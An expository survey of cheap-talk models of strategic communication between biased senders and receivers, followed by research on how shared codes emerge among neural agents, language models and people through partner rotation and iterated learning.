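Heads with small needs stay honest because, if they claimed "above" and the talk then stopped, they could end up with far too much money. If the talk always went on, the claim would carry no risk, and the three intervals would collapse, since a bias of 1/10 allows only two. The head's later answer can't go into the first message, because an officer who already knew which side of 0.4 the need was on would use that knowledge after a stop too, which would remove the risk. The rule for shared interests therefore fails here. The equilibrium also requires both players to treat a stop as final, although both would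 gain on average by talking on.

For all this ingenuity, the officer's average loss falls only from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that it can't fall further. No form of unenforced communication, even through a neutral mediator, brings the average loss below b(1 − b)/3. A conversation of limited length reaches that floor if and only if b is at most 1/8. Putting numbers into the two formulas shows how little there is to gain:

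| Bias | Loss, best single message | Loss, best conversation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.6% |
| 1/12 | 0.0278 | 0.0255 | 8.3% |
| 1/10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 2.7% |
| 1/8 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 | 0% |

How much extra rounds help depends on where the intervals fall. At b = 1/8, the best equilibrium with one round of talk already gives the lowest type of sender exactly the act it wants. Goltsman and colleagues found that this is the condition for reaching the floor on expected loss, so more rounds cannot help there.

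Further rounds of talk matter more in principle when b is above 1/4, where a single message conveys nothing. Krishna and Morgan found a second kind of conversation that works for biases up to 1/√8, or about 0.354. In one such equilibrium for b = 0.3, the head first says whether the need is ordinary, meaning between about 0.042 and 0.97. If it is, the officer grants 0.506. If not, a joint lottery ends the talk 79% of the time, and the officer grants about 0.42, knowing only that the need is extreme. In the remaining cases the head says which extreme it is. The average loss is about 0.079, against 0.083 for silence. The head's admission that the need is extreme is credible because the head makes it before knowing whether there will be a chance to say which extreme it is.

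Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, extended this to longer conversations, in which one more group of senders identifies itself in each round and a lottery decides whether the talk continues. For biases between 1/8 and 1/√8, every added round raises both players' payoffs, however many rounds there already are. Players whose interests are closer than this need only two rounds. Above 1/√8 no informative equilibrium of this type exists, and nobody has shown whether another type does. Above 1/2 even a mediator can't help.

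Below 1/2, a mediator can always reach the floor, but only by adding noise. A mediator who passed on exactly what the head said would add nothing, since the head could have said it directly. If the mediator sometimes recommends the same low grant whatever the report, exaggeration is less reliably rewarded, and the head reports more honestly. The lottery has the same effect in a conversation without a third party.

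Repeated play can also help, since the officer can threaten to stop listening to a head who seems to exaggerate. By the usual theory of repeated games, patient players can then reach the receiver's ideal outcome. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) argue that such threats are hard to carry out, because both players have reason to call off a punishment that hurts them both. They prove that no outcome close to the receiver's ideal can be sustained once players can renegotiate. The efficient outcomes that can be sustained are compromises between what the two players want.

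### When the receiver decides what the sender learns

The head can exaggerate the need by small amounts because they know it exactly from the beginning. In Ivanov's *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk* (2015), the sender starts out ignorant of the state. In each period the receiver chooses a test of the state, the sender alone sees the result and sends a message about it, and the receiver then chooses the next test. Ivanov constructs a sequence of tests that gradually refines the sender's information, keeps the sender honest at every step, and lets the receiver learn the state as precisely as it likes within part of the range.

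For example, suppose b is 1/20 and the officer uses a series of yes-or-no tests with a falling cutoff. The officer first asks whether the need is above a number just short of 1, then whether it is above a slightly smaller number, and so on. When the answer is yes, the officer grants the amount just asked about and the testing ends.

If the result is yes at a cutoff of 0.5, the head knows that the need is about 0.5 and would like a grant of 0.55. But the head has already reported that the need was not above 0.55, so any lie still available would bring a smaller grant. If the result is no, the head knows only that the need is somewhere below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. A false yes would then bring a grant of 0.5, which is usually far too much, and the head's average loss would be 0.061. Reporting truthfully and continuing gives an average loss of about 0.004.

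The temptation grows as the cutoff falls, because a false yes then overshoots by less. For a head who has learned only that the need is below c, the average loss from a false yes is

c²/3 − bc + b²

At c = 0.2 this is 0.0058, which equals the head's loss if the tests stop there and the officer grants 0.1. The officer should therefore stop the tests at 0.2, or at 4b in general. The officer then learns needs above 0.2 almost exactly, and the officer's average loss approaches 0.0007, less than a twentieth of the loss in the best conversation with a fully informed head.

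The gain is so much larger than in Krishna and Morgan's conversations because the receiver controls what the sender knows. That is a strong assumption. It may hold when a client commissions an expert's studies one at a time, but it doesn't hold when the sender is a department head who has run the project for years.

### Two experts, in turn or at once

A decision maker who can't control what one expert knows can consult a second. Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001) studies two informed experts, the second of whom speaks after hearing the first. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting one. An expert who wants a larger grant, for example, has no reason to correct the other's exaggeration. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, but it never fully reveals the state if each speaks only once.

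A simple rule shows how a second expert helps and where that help ends. Suppose the need is 0.50. Anna, who speaks first, would like 0.55, and Ben would like 0.45. The officer grants Anna's figure if Ben agrees with it and 0.10 less if he objects. If Anna says 0.50, Ben is equally far from his wish either way, so he may as well agree. If she says 0.53, Ben objects because he prefers 0.43, and Anna gets less than the 0.50 she would have got by being honest. Small exaggerations therefore hurt her. But if she says 0.65, Ben objects again and the officer grants 0.55, exactly what Anna wanted. Cleverer rules do better, but Krishna and Morgan proved that none always brings out the whole truth. They also found that an extended debate, in which one expert can rebut the other, may do so.

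Experts who speak at the same time can't adapt to each other, and the officer can compare their answers. Wolitzky describes an equilibrium in which both report the exact state and the officer punishes any disagreement with an act that both dislike, so neither gains by lying alone. This equilibrium is fragile because an honest expert's occasional mistake about the need also triggers the punishment. Marco Battaglini (2002) therefore asked which equilibria survive when each expert has a small chance of observing a random state. If the state is a single number and the biases are large enough, no fully revealing equilibrium survives.

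Battaglini found the opposite when there are two or more dimensions. Suppose the officer has to fund buildings and staff. One expert wants too much for buildings and is impartial about staff, while the other wants too much for staff and is impartial about buildings. The officer asks each expert only about the subject on which that expert is impartial. Neither expert's report affects the amount they would like to inflate, so both can tell the truth. In general, the two biases only have to point in different directions, and each expert reports on whatever lies at right angles to their own bias.

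The scheme assumes that any combination of reports is possible. If the two needs can't add up to more than a fixed total, the expert who favours buildings can get a larger building grant by understating the need for staff. Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi (2008) proved that when the possible states form a bounded region with a smooth edge, no robust equilibrium reveals everything. Lu (2017) imposed a broad robustness condition on a version of the one-dimensional model with several senders and found that they reveal only partial information, in intervals, much as a single sender does. In his analysis, a decision maker does best by consulting experts with small, opposite biases.

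### Should the decision maker speak first?

With shared interests and small messages, the player who knows what is needed should speak first, but conflicting interests weaken that advice. If the receiver has no private information, its messages help only as one half of a joint lottery. A receiver with private information may, like the sender, be tempted to misreport it. Suppose the officer has a rough estimate of the project's need. If announcing a low estimate drew a more precise answer from the head than announcing a high one, an officer with a high estimate might be tempted to announce a low one too, and the head would learn to disregard both announcements. A research project summary in the grants database Grantome mentions many circumstances in which back-and-forth talk brings no gain in information even when the decision maker is informed.

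Moving first helps the receiver when the first move is more than talk. In Ivanov's model, the receiver gains by choosing the tests that determine what the sender can know. Krishna and Morgan (2018), in their dictionary entry *Cheap Talk*, add that a decision maker can get better information by writing a contract with the expert, which binds the decision maker in a way an announcement doesn't.

### How people and learning programs behave

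People reveal more than these models predict. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang ran the best-known test in 2006. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, the receiver chose an act from 1 to 9, and the sender wanted an act higher than the state by a fixed gap, which differed between treatments. With a gap of 4, theory predicts that messages convey no information, because a sender who saw 1 wants 5, which is also what a receiver would choose without any message. With a gap of 2, the sender can credibly separate only state 1 from the rest. Cai and Wang found that senders told the truth more often than in the most informative equilibrium, and that receivers relied on the messages more than they should have. As theory predicts, messages conveyed less information as the conflict grew.

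They explain this by the spiral in which senders add b and receivers subtract it. Some senders report the state. Others add to it because they expect to be believed, and some receivers subtract because they expect the addition. If most people stop after a step or two, the messages still depend on the state, and an attentive receiver can use them. This truth-telling might fade with enough practice against partners who exploit it, but a laboratory session gives people only limited practice.

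Advice can also be useful despite a conflict of interest when the adviser doesn't care about being honest. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who earns the same from either sale and nothing if the buyer walks away. The buyer's values for each good and for buying nothing are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. If the seller says nothing useful, either good is worth ½ on average to the buyer, who buys half the time. If the seller truthfully says which good is better, that good is worth ⅔ on average, and the buyer buys two-thirds of the time. The seller gains nothing by naming the wrong one. Chung and Harbaugh tested a game of this kind with people, and most of their results agreed with the theory. Recommendations made buyers less likely to walk away. When buyers knew that the expert earned more from one of the options, they partly discounted a recommendation for it.

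In 2018, Kris Cao and colleagues reported that self-interested neural agents in a bargaining game did not learn to use messages that had no fixed meaning and no direct effect on reward, whereas agents that cared about each other's reward did. Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues qualified this result in 2021. They varied how far apart two players' preferred acts were, and found that agents trained with ordinary learning algorithms communicated under partial conflict, and communicated more when their interests overlapped more. Messages also became useful in the bargaining game after a small rule change let both agents benefit from them.

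In 2023 Daniele Condorelli and Massimiliano Furlan had simple reinforcement learners play Crawford and Sobel's game. Sender and receiver came close to equilibrium play, and their messages carried less information as the bias grew. At intermediate biases the amount matched the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. So these learners stayed near the theoretical limit that Cai and Wang's subjects exceeded, perhaps because they began with no habit of telling the truth and no expectation of hearing it. They exchanged only one message per round, and it is an open question whether learners with more rounds would discover something like a joint lottery. At a bias of 1/10, a joint lottery could reduce the receiver's loss by at most about 3%, so a learning algorithm would have little feedback to learn from.

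## What happens when a code must serve new partners and new learners?

Two players who have learned together can end up with a code that nobody else understands. With n states there are n × (n − 1) × … × 1 signalling systems, or 40,320 for eight states. Suppose two pairs have each settled on one of these at random and always succeed. If the sender of one pair then plays with the receiver of the other, each message has a one in eight chance of leading to the right act, which is no better than guessing. Neural networks have a further problem, because a receiver that has co-adapted with one sender may have memorised that sender's messages as wholes.

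If partners rotate, a sender gains little from habits that only one receiver shares, so one might expect rotation to produce a common code, and perhaps a better one.

### Larger groups and harder games

Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Emergent Communication at Scale*. They trained groups of 1, 10 and 50 senders with as many receivers, and paired them at random at every step. The sender saw a photograph and wrote ten symbols from an alphabet of twenty, and the receiver looked for the photograph among 1,024 candidates. Most neural experiments at the time used a single pair and fewer than twenty candidates. The photographs came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, or ImageNet, which shows objects and animals. The table gives success on new photographs.

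| Group | Faces | Objects and animals |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, average of ten runs | 89.0% | 96.1% |
| One pair, best of ten runs | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| 10 pairs | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| 50 pairs | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| 50 pairs, with imitation | 92.8% | 96.7% |

Training with more partners did not reliably raise accuracy. But a group's score is averaged over all combinations of the senders and receivers tested, so rotating partners did produce a common code, with almost no loss of accuracy. Groups gained more when the researchers periodically picked the best of a few senders and trained the others to copy its messages.

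The number of candidates in training mattered more. Single pairs that had trained with 64, 256 and 1,024 candidates scored 87%, 93% and 96% when they had to choose among 1,024. With 16 candidates at test, all of them scored above 99.7%, so their codes would have looked almost equally good in the small games typical of earlier work. Training with more candidates also made the codes easier for new receivers to learn. Chaabouni and colleagues froze senders that had trained on faces and taught their messages to new receivers. The new receivers scored 56% if the sender had trained with 16 candidates and 84% if it had trained with 1,024.

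Codes transferred poorly to new kinds of picture. The scores of pairs trained on ImageNet fell from 96% to 37% when they had to communicate about faces. Two of these pairs differed by only 0.23 percentage points on ImageNet, yet one scored 28% on faces and the other 68%.

### Successful misunderstandings

Partners can also succeed every time while disagreeing about what their messages mean. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) had simple reinforcement learners swap the roles of sender and receiver. There were two states, a red and a green light, and two acts, opening and closing a switch. No learner knew which act suited which light. The sender never saw the act, the receiver never saw the light, and both learned only whether they had succeeded.

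Under these conditions nothing connects the way an agent sends with the way it interprets. Write s for the code in which an agent sends and r for the code in which it reads. Two agents, A and B, always succeed if

r(B) = s(A) and r(A) = s(B)

Neither equation makes s(A) equal to s(B). A may send m₀ for red while B sends m₁ for red, and each reads the other correctly. If A received its own message, it would do the wrong thing. Adding a third agent, C, who plays with both, gives

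r(A) = s(B) = s(C), r(B) = s(A) = s(C), r(C) = s(A) = s(B)

and now all six must be the same code.

Kondylidis and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times. In each run, agents had 10,000 rounds to develop a code and another 10,000 after a change of partners. The payoff was 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, so an average payoff of 0.80 means 90% success.

| First phase | Payoff | Sender would have acted as the receiver did | Second phase | Final payoff |
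|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.00 | 49% | A newcomer joins | 0.80 |
| Three agents, all of whom meet | 0.99 | 98% | A newcomer joins | 0.99 |
| Three agents, two of whom never meet | 0.99 | 50% | All of them meet | 0.71 |

Some pairs in the first row shared a code and others used opposite ones. A newcomer who meets two agents with opposite codes can understand only one of them and be understood by only one, so four of the six combinations of sender and receiver work. The groups that started with a shared code recovered fully. To produce the overall figure, the others must have averaged about 80% success, which is higher than the four in six expected. Some may have added messages, since vocabularies averaged 2.75 words and two are enough.

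Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that a shared code requires at least three agents, all of whom can meet. By the equations above, a weaker condition is enough, since five agents in a ring, each meeting only its two neighbours, would also have to share one code. Misunderstanding remains possible when the agents form two camps and meet only members of the other camp, as a single pair does. In a version with two camps of two, about half the runs again ended in misunderstanding.

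### How iterated learning works

The newcomers in that experiment could still play with the agents who had made the code. In iterated learning the old players leave, and all that remains of their code is a sample of what they produced. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning*, divide each generation into three steps:

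1. Learning: a new sender trains on states paired with the messages that the previous sender gave them.
2. Interaction: the new sender plays the signalling game with a new receiver, and both adjust to the results.
3. Transmission: the sender names a set of states, and these pairs become the training material for the next generation.

The sample usually leaves out many states. Suppose that there are 27 pictures, one for each combination of three shapes, three colours and three amounts, and that each learner studies 14 of them. If the names are unrelated to one another, the learner has no way of knowing the other 13 and must make them up. A name survives one generation with probability 14/27 and ten generations with probability

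(14/27)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0014

so after ten generations probably none of the original names is left. Now suppose that each name has one syllable for the shape, one for the colour and one for the amount. There are only nine syllables to learn, and a random 14 pictures include all nine values more than 99.8% of the time. The learner can in principle work out the missing names, so the code passes on almost unchanged. Unrelated names go on changing until some regularity appears that learners can extend to pictures they have not seen. Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014), in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, accordingly treat compositional rules as an adaptation to this narrow passage between generations.

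A code that uses one name for everything is even easier to pass on, because a single example is enough to learn it. Learning alone tends to push codes toward this, because when a learner forgets that two pictures had different names and uses one name for both, the next learner never sees the distinction. Step 2 works against this, since a receiver who gets the same name for two pictures will sometimes pick the wrong one.

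### Chains of people

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, ran chains of ten people who did not interact with each other. Each person studied nonsense names for 14 of 27 coloured, moving shapes, then named all 27, and the next person was taught from those answers. The names became easier to learn, but in the first experiment this was largely because people used the same name for more and more shapes.

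In a second experiment the researchers removed duplicate names from the material before the next person saw it. Carr (2017) describes one chain in which names for blue shapes came to begin with "l-" and names for shapes that moved in a spiral came to end in "-pilu", although nobody had designed these parts. The filter was artificial, though, because the experimenters removed names that people would ordinarily drop after being misunderstood.

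Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015), in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, used real communication instead. They concluded from simulations of rational learners and experiments with people that structure comes from a trade-off between ease of learning and usefulness in communication, and that neither is enough alone. Two people who only have to understand each other can use a separate arbitrary name for every picture, but reusable parts become an advantage when new learners must also learn the names.

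### Chains of neural networks

In a game used by Guo and colleagues, the sender saw a bag with zero to five objects of one type and zero to five of another, which makes 36 possible bags, and wrote up to two letters from an alphabet of ten. The receiver had to find the bag among 15 candidates. Pairs that just kept playing never developed a compositional code. In the chains, topographic similarity rose over the generations when the network received the bag as two separate numbers or as a picture, but the code stayed unstructured when it received an unordered collection of objects.

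Each new sender got 2,000 examples that covered all the bags, so missing examples cannot explain this result. The researchers instead limited practice, setting the number of training steps so that a sender could fully learn a compositional code. A sender learning a less regular code may have needed more. The receivers' speed of learning seems to have determined the outcome. In a separate test, fresh receivers learned a compositional code faster than the alternatives in the two formats where structure had emerged, but not with unordered collections. The researchers ran only one chain per format, though they say that earlier trial runs gave similar patterns. Yi Ren, Guo and colleagues developed the method further in 2020, and Talebirad and colleagues cite their work as evidence that structure emerges more reliably under iterated learning.

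Kumar and Joseph (2025), in *Emergence of Recursive Language through Bootstrapping and Iterated Learning*, kept the old agents and added new ones. A sender had to guide a receiver to one of six points on a map, describing each step by distance, direction and colour with a vocabulary of 25 words. For a target two steps away, the message joined two such descriptions, the second starting where the first ended. They call this one level of recursion.

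Two agents started the code. One newcomer joined at dialogue 5,000 and another at dialogue 10,000, each acting at first only as a receiver. Success dropped after each arrival and then recovered, and by epoch 12,000 all four agents used nearly the same words. Fewer than 5% of trials failed. The newcomers could learn a code with messages of this kind, but the experiment does not show that their arrival helped to create it, because the program supplied the concepts and there was no comparison group without newcomers.

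### Chains of language models, and people who play with them

In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) used 27 text descriptions as stimuli, combining three shapes, three colours and three amounts. The agents were copies of the language model Llama 3 70B, and they were given random names such as "watopo" for 15 of the stimuli. The model's parameters never changed, but each agent had a list of names in its prompt and replaced an entry whenever it produced a new name. Two agents played four rounds of 30 games and then named all 27 stimuli.

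The players succeeded about 70% of the time in the first round and 75% later, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Their names became more regular as they played. In the most structured run, names for single objects mostly ended in "su", names for two objects in "pepi" and names for three in "pitite". The names often left out colour, so "ginupepi" meant two objects of the second shape whether they were orange, green or blue.

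Six of these codes then passed through chains of eight generations. After one generation, the agents copied the names with far fewer errors. But the share of distinct names fell from 71% to 52%, or about 14 names for 27 stimuli, and the names grew longer. Success did not improve. Topographic similarity did not rise significantly either, although the researchers passed on only the more structured of the two agents' codes each time.

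The game may have put too little pressure on the agents to keep their names distinct. Suppose two of the 15 stimuli share a name. When one of them is the target and the three distractors are random, the other is among the distractors 3 times in 14, and the receiver still guesses right in half of those cases. The shared name therefore lowers success on either one by only about 11 percentage points.

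*Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) used the same game to compare 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of models and 15 mixed pairs within a single generation. After studying the 15 names, people could reproduce only 10% of them, while models could reproduce 45%. Pairs of people nevertheless improved from 52% success in the first round to 80% in the last. They kept 84% of their names distinct, compared with 62% for the models, and their names were shorter. Some repeated a word to show number, so "pufepufe" meant two green shapes.

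Pairs of a person and a model succeeded 66% of the time, less often than human pairs or model pairs, and their names were more like those of human pairs than of model pairs. The models apparently adapted to their partners more than the people did. All participants had been told their partner was human, and nine of the 15 who played with a model believed it.

### Conventions across a whole population

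Large groups of language models can also settle on a convention without a teacher, according to a 2025 study by Ariel Flint Ashery and others that Talebirad and colleagues mention. Agents met in random pairs, each picked a name from the same list, and they scored if the names matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent games. The game had no hidden state, so it tested agreement and not the transfer of information. The populations converged on a single name, and some names won more often than others even when an agent without any history had no preference among them. A large enough minority that stuck to another name could win over the rest.

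Once many senders and receivers rely on a code, changing it is risky, because they misunderstand each other if only one side changes. *The rise and evolution of a referential code* studies such a change in simulated bees. Honeybees dance to show nestmates where food is. Species with horizontal combs point straight at the food, but dancers on a vertical comb cannot, so they turn the food's angle from the sun into an angle from the vertical.

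The simulation had 60 colonies of 80 workers, and colonies that gathered more food left more offspring. Each colony inherited two numbers, one for how much its dancers relied on gravity and one for how much its followers did, and both changed slightly at random in every generation. The further apart the two numbers were, the worse the followers' sense of direction. Steeper combs brought a bonus, which gradually made the old code less usable.

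After a computer search for favourable conditions, the best ones were each simulated in 100 fresh runs. Under one assumption about how followers read a dance on a sloping comb, 95 runs ended with steep combs and with dancers and followers relying mainly on gravity; under another, 90 did. The share of successful foraging trips stayed above 2% in all of these runs, so none met the study's definition of a breakdown. That threshold is low, so communication may still have suffered for a time. The gradual change also depends on letting bees mix the two codes. If each bee had to use only one, the rest would not understand those that switched early.

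### Where does the structure come from?

Researchers disagree about whether structured codes come from transmission, from the size of the group or from the learners' own biases. The argument for biases has a mathematical basis. In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analysed chains of learners who all begin with the same expectations, a probability P(h) for each possible code h. A learner sees a sample d and adopts a code h′ with the probability that Bayes' rule gives it. If one generation's codes are distributed according to P, so are the next generation's:

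Σ P(h) · P(d | h) · P(h′ | d) = Σ P(d) · P(h′ | d) = P(h′)

The first sum runs over all codes and samples, and the second over samples. Such a chain generally ends up reflecting the learners' prior expectations, whatever the first code was. The sample size affects only how fast this happens.

The conclusion changes if learners always adopt the likeliest code. Suppose learners initially give a structured code a probability of 60% and an unstructured one 40%, and half of all samples fit both equally well. If they choose in proportion to the probabilities, they use the structured code 60% of the time in the long run. If they always choose the likelier code, they switch to the structured one at the first ambiguous sample and never abandon it, so every chain ends with the structured code. Transmission can thus turn a weak preference into a universal rule. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that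 something similar made the language models' codes so quick to learn.

Some structure also appears without communication. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017) had people memorise and recall sequences, with each person's recalled versions going to the next. The sequences came to share reusable chunks, which the researchers attribute to the limits of memory. Because the sequences did not stand for anything, the result concerns the form of messages and not how their parts come to have meanings.

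The evidence that larger groups develop more structured languages comes mainly from people. In experiments published by Limor Raviv and colleagues in 2019, groups developed structured languages without any new generations, and larger groups' languages were more systematic. Chaabouni and colleagues found no such benefit for neural networks, but they measured accuracy and ease of learning, because topographic similarity proved a poor guide to how well codes for photographs generalised. In 2022, Mathieu Rita and colleagues suggested that the difference arises because people learn at different speeds. In their simulations, larger groups developed more structured codes when the agents' learning speeds also varied.

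Guo and colleagues' number game suggests that these explanations are compatible. Structure emerged only in chains, and only when the input format made a structured code easier for receivers to learn. Neither experiment varied group size, learner turnover and input format together, so neither shows how much each contributes.
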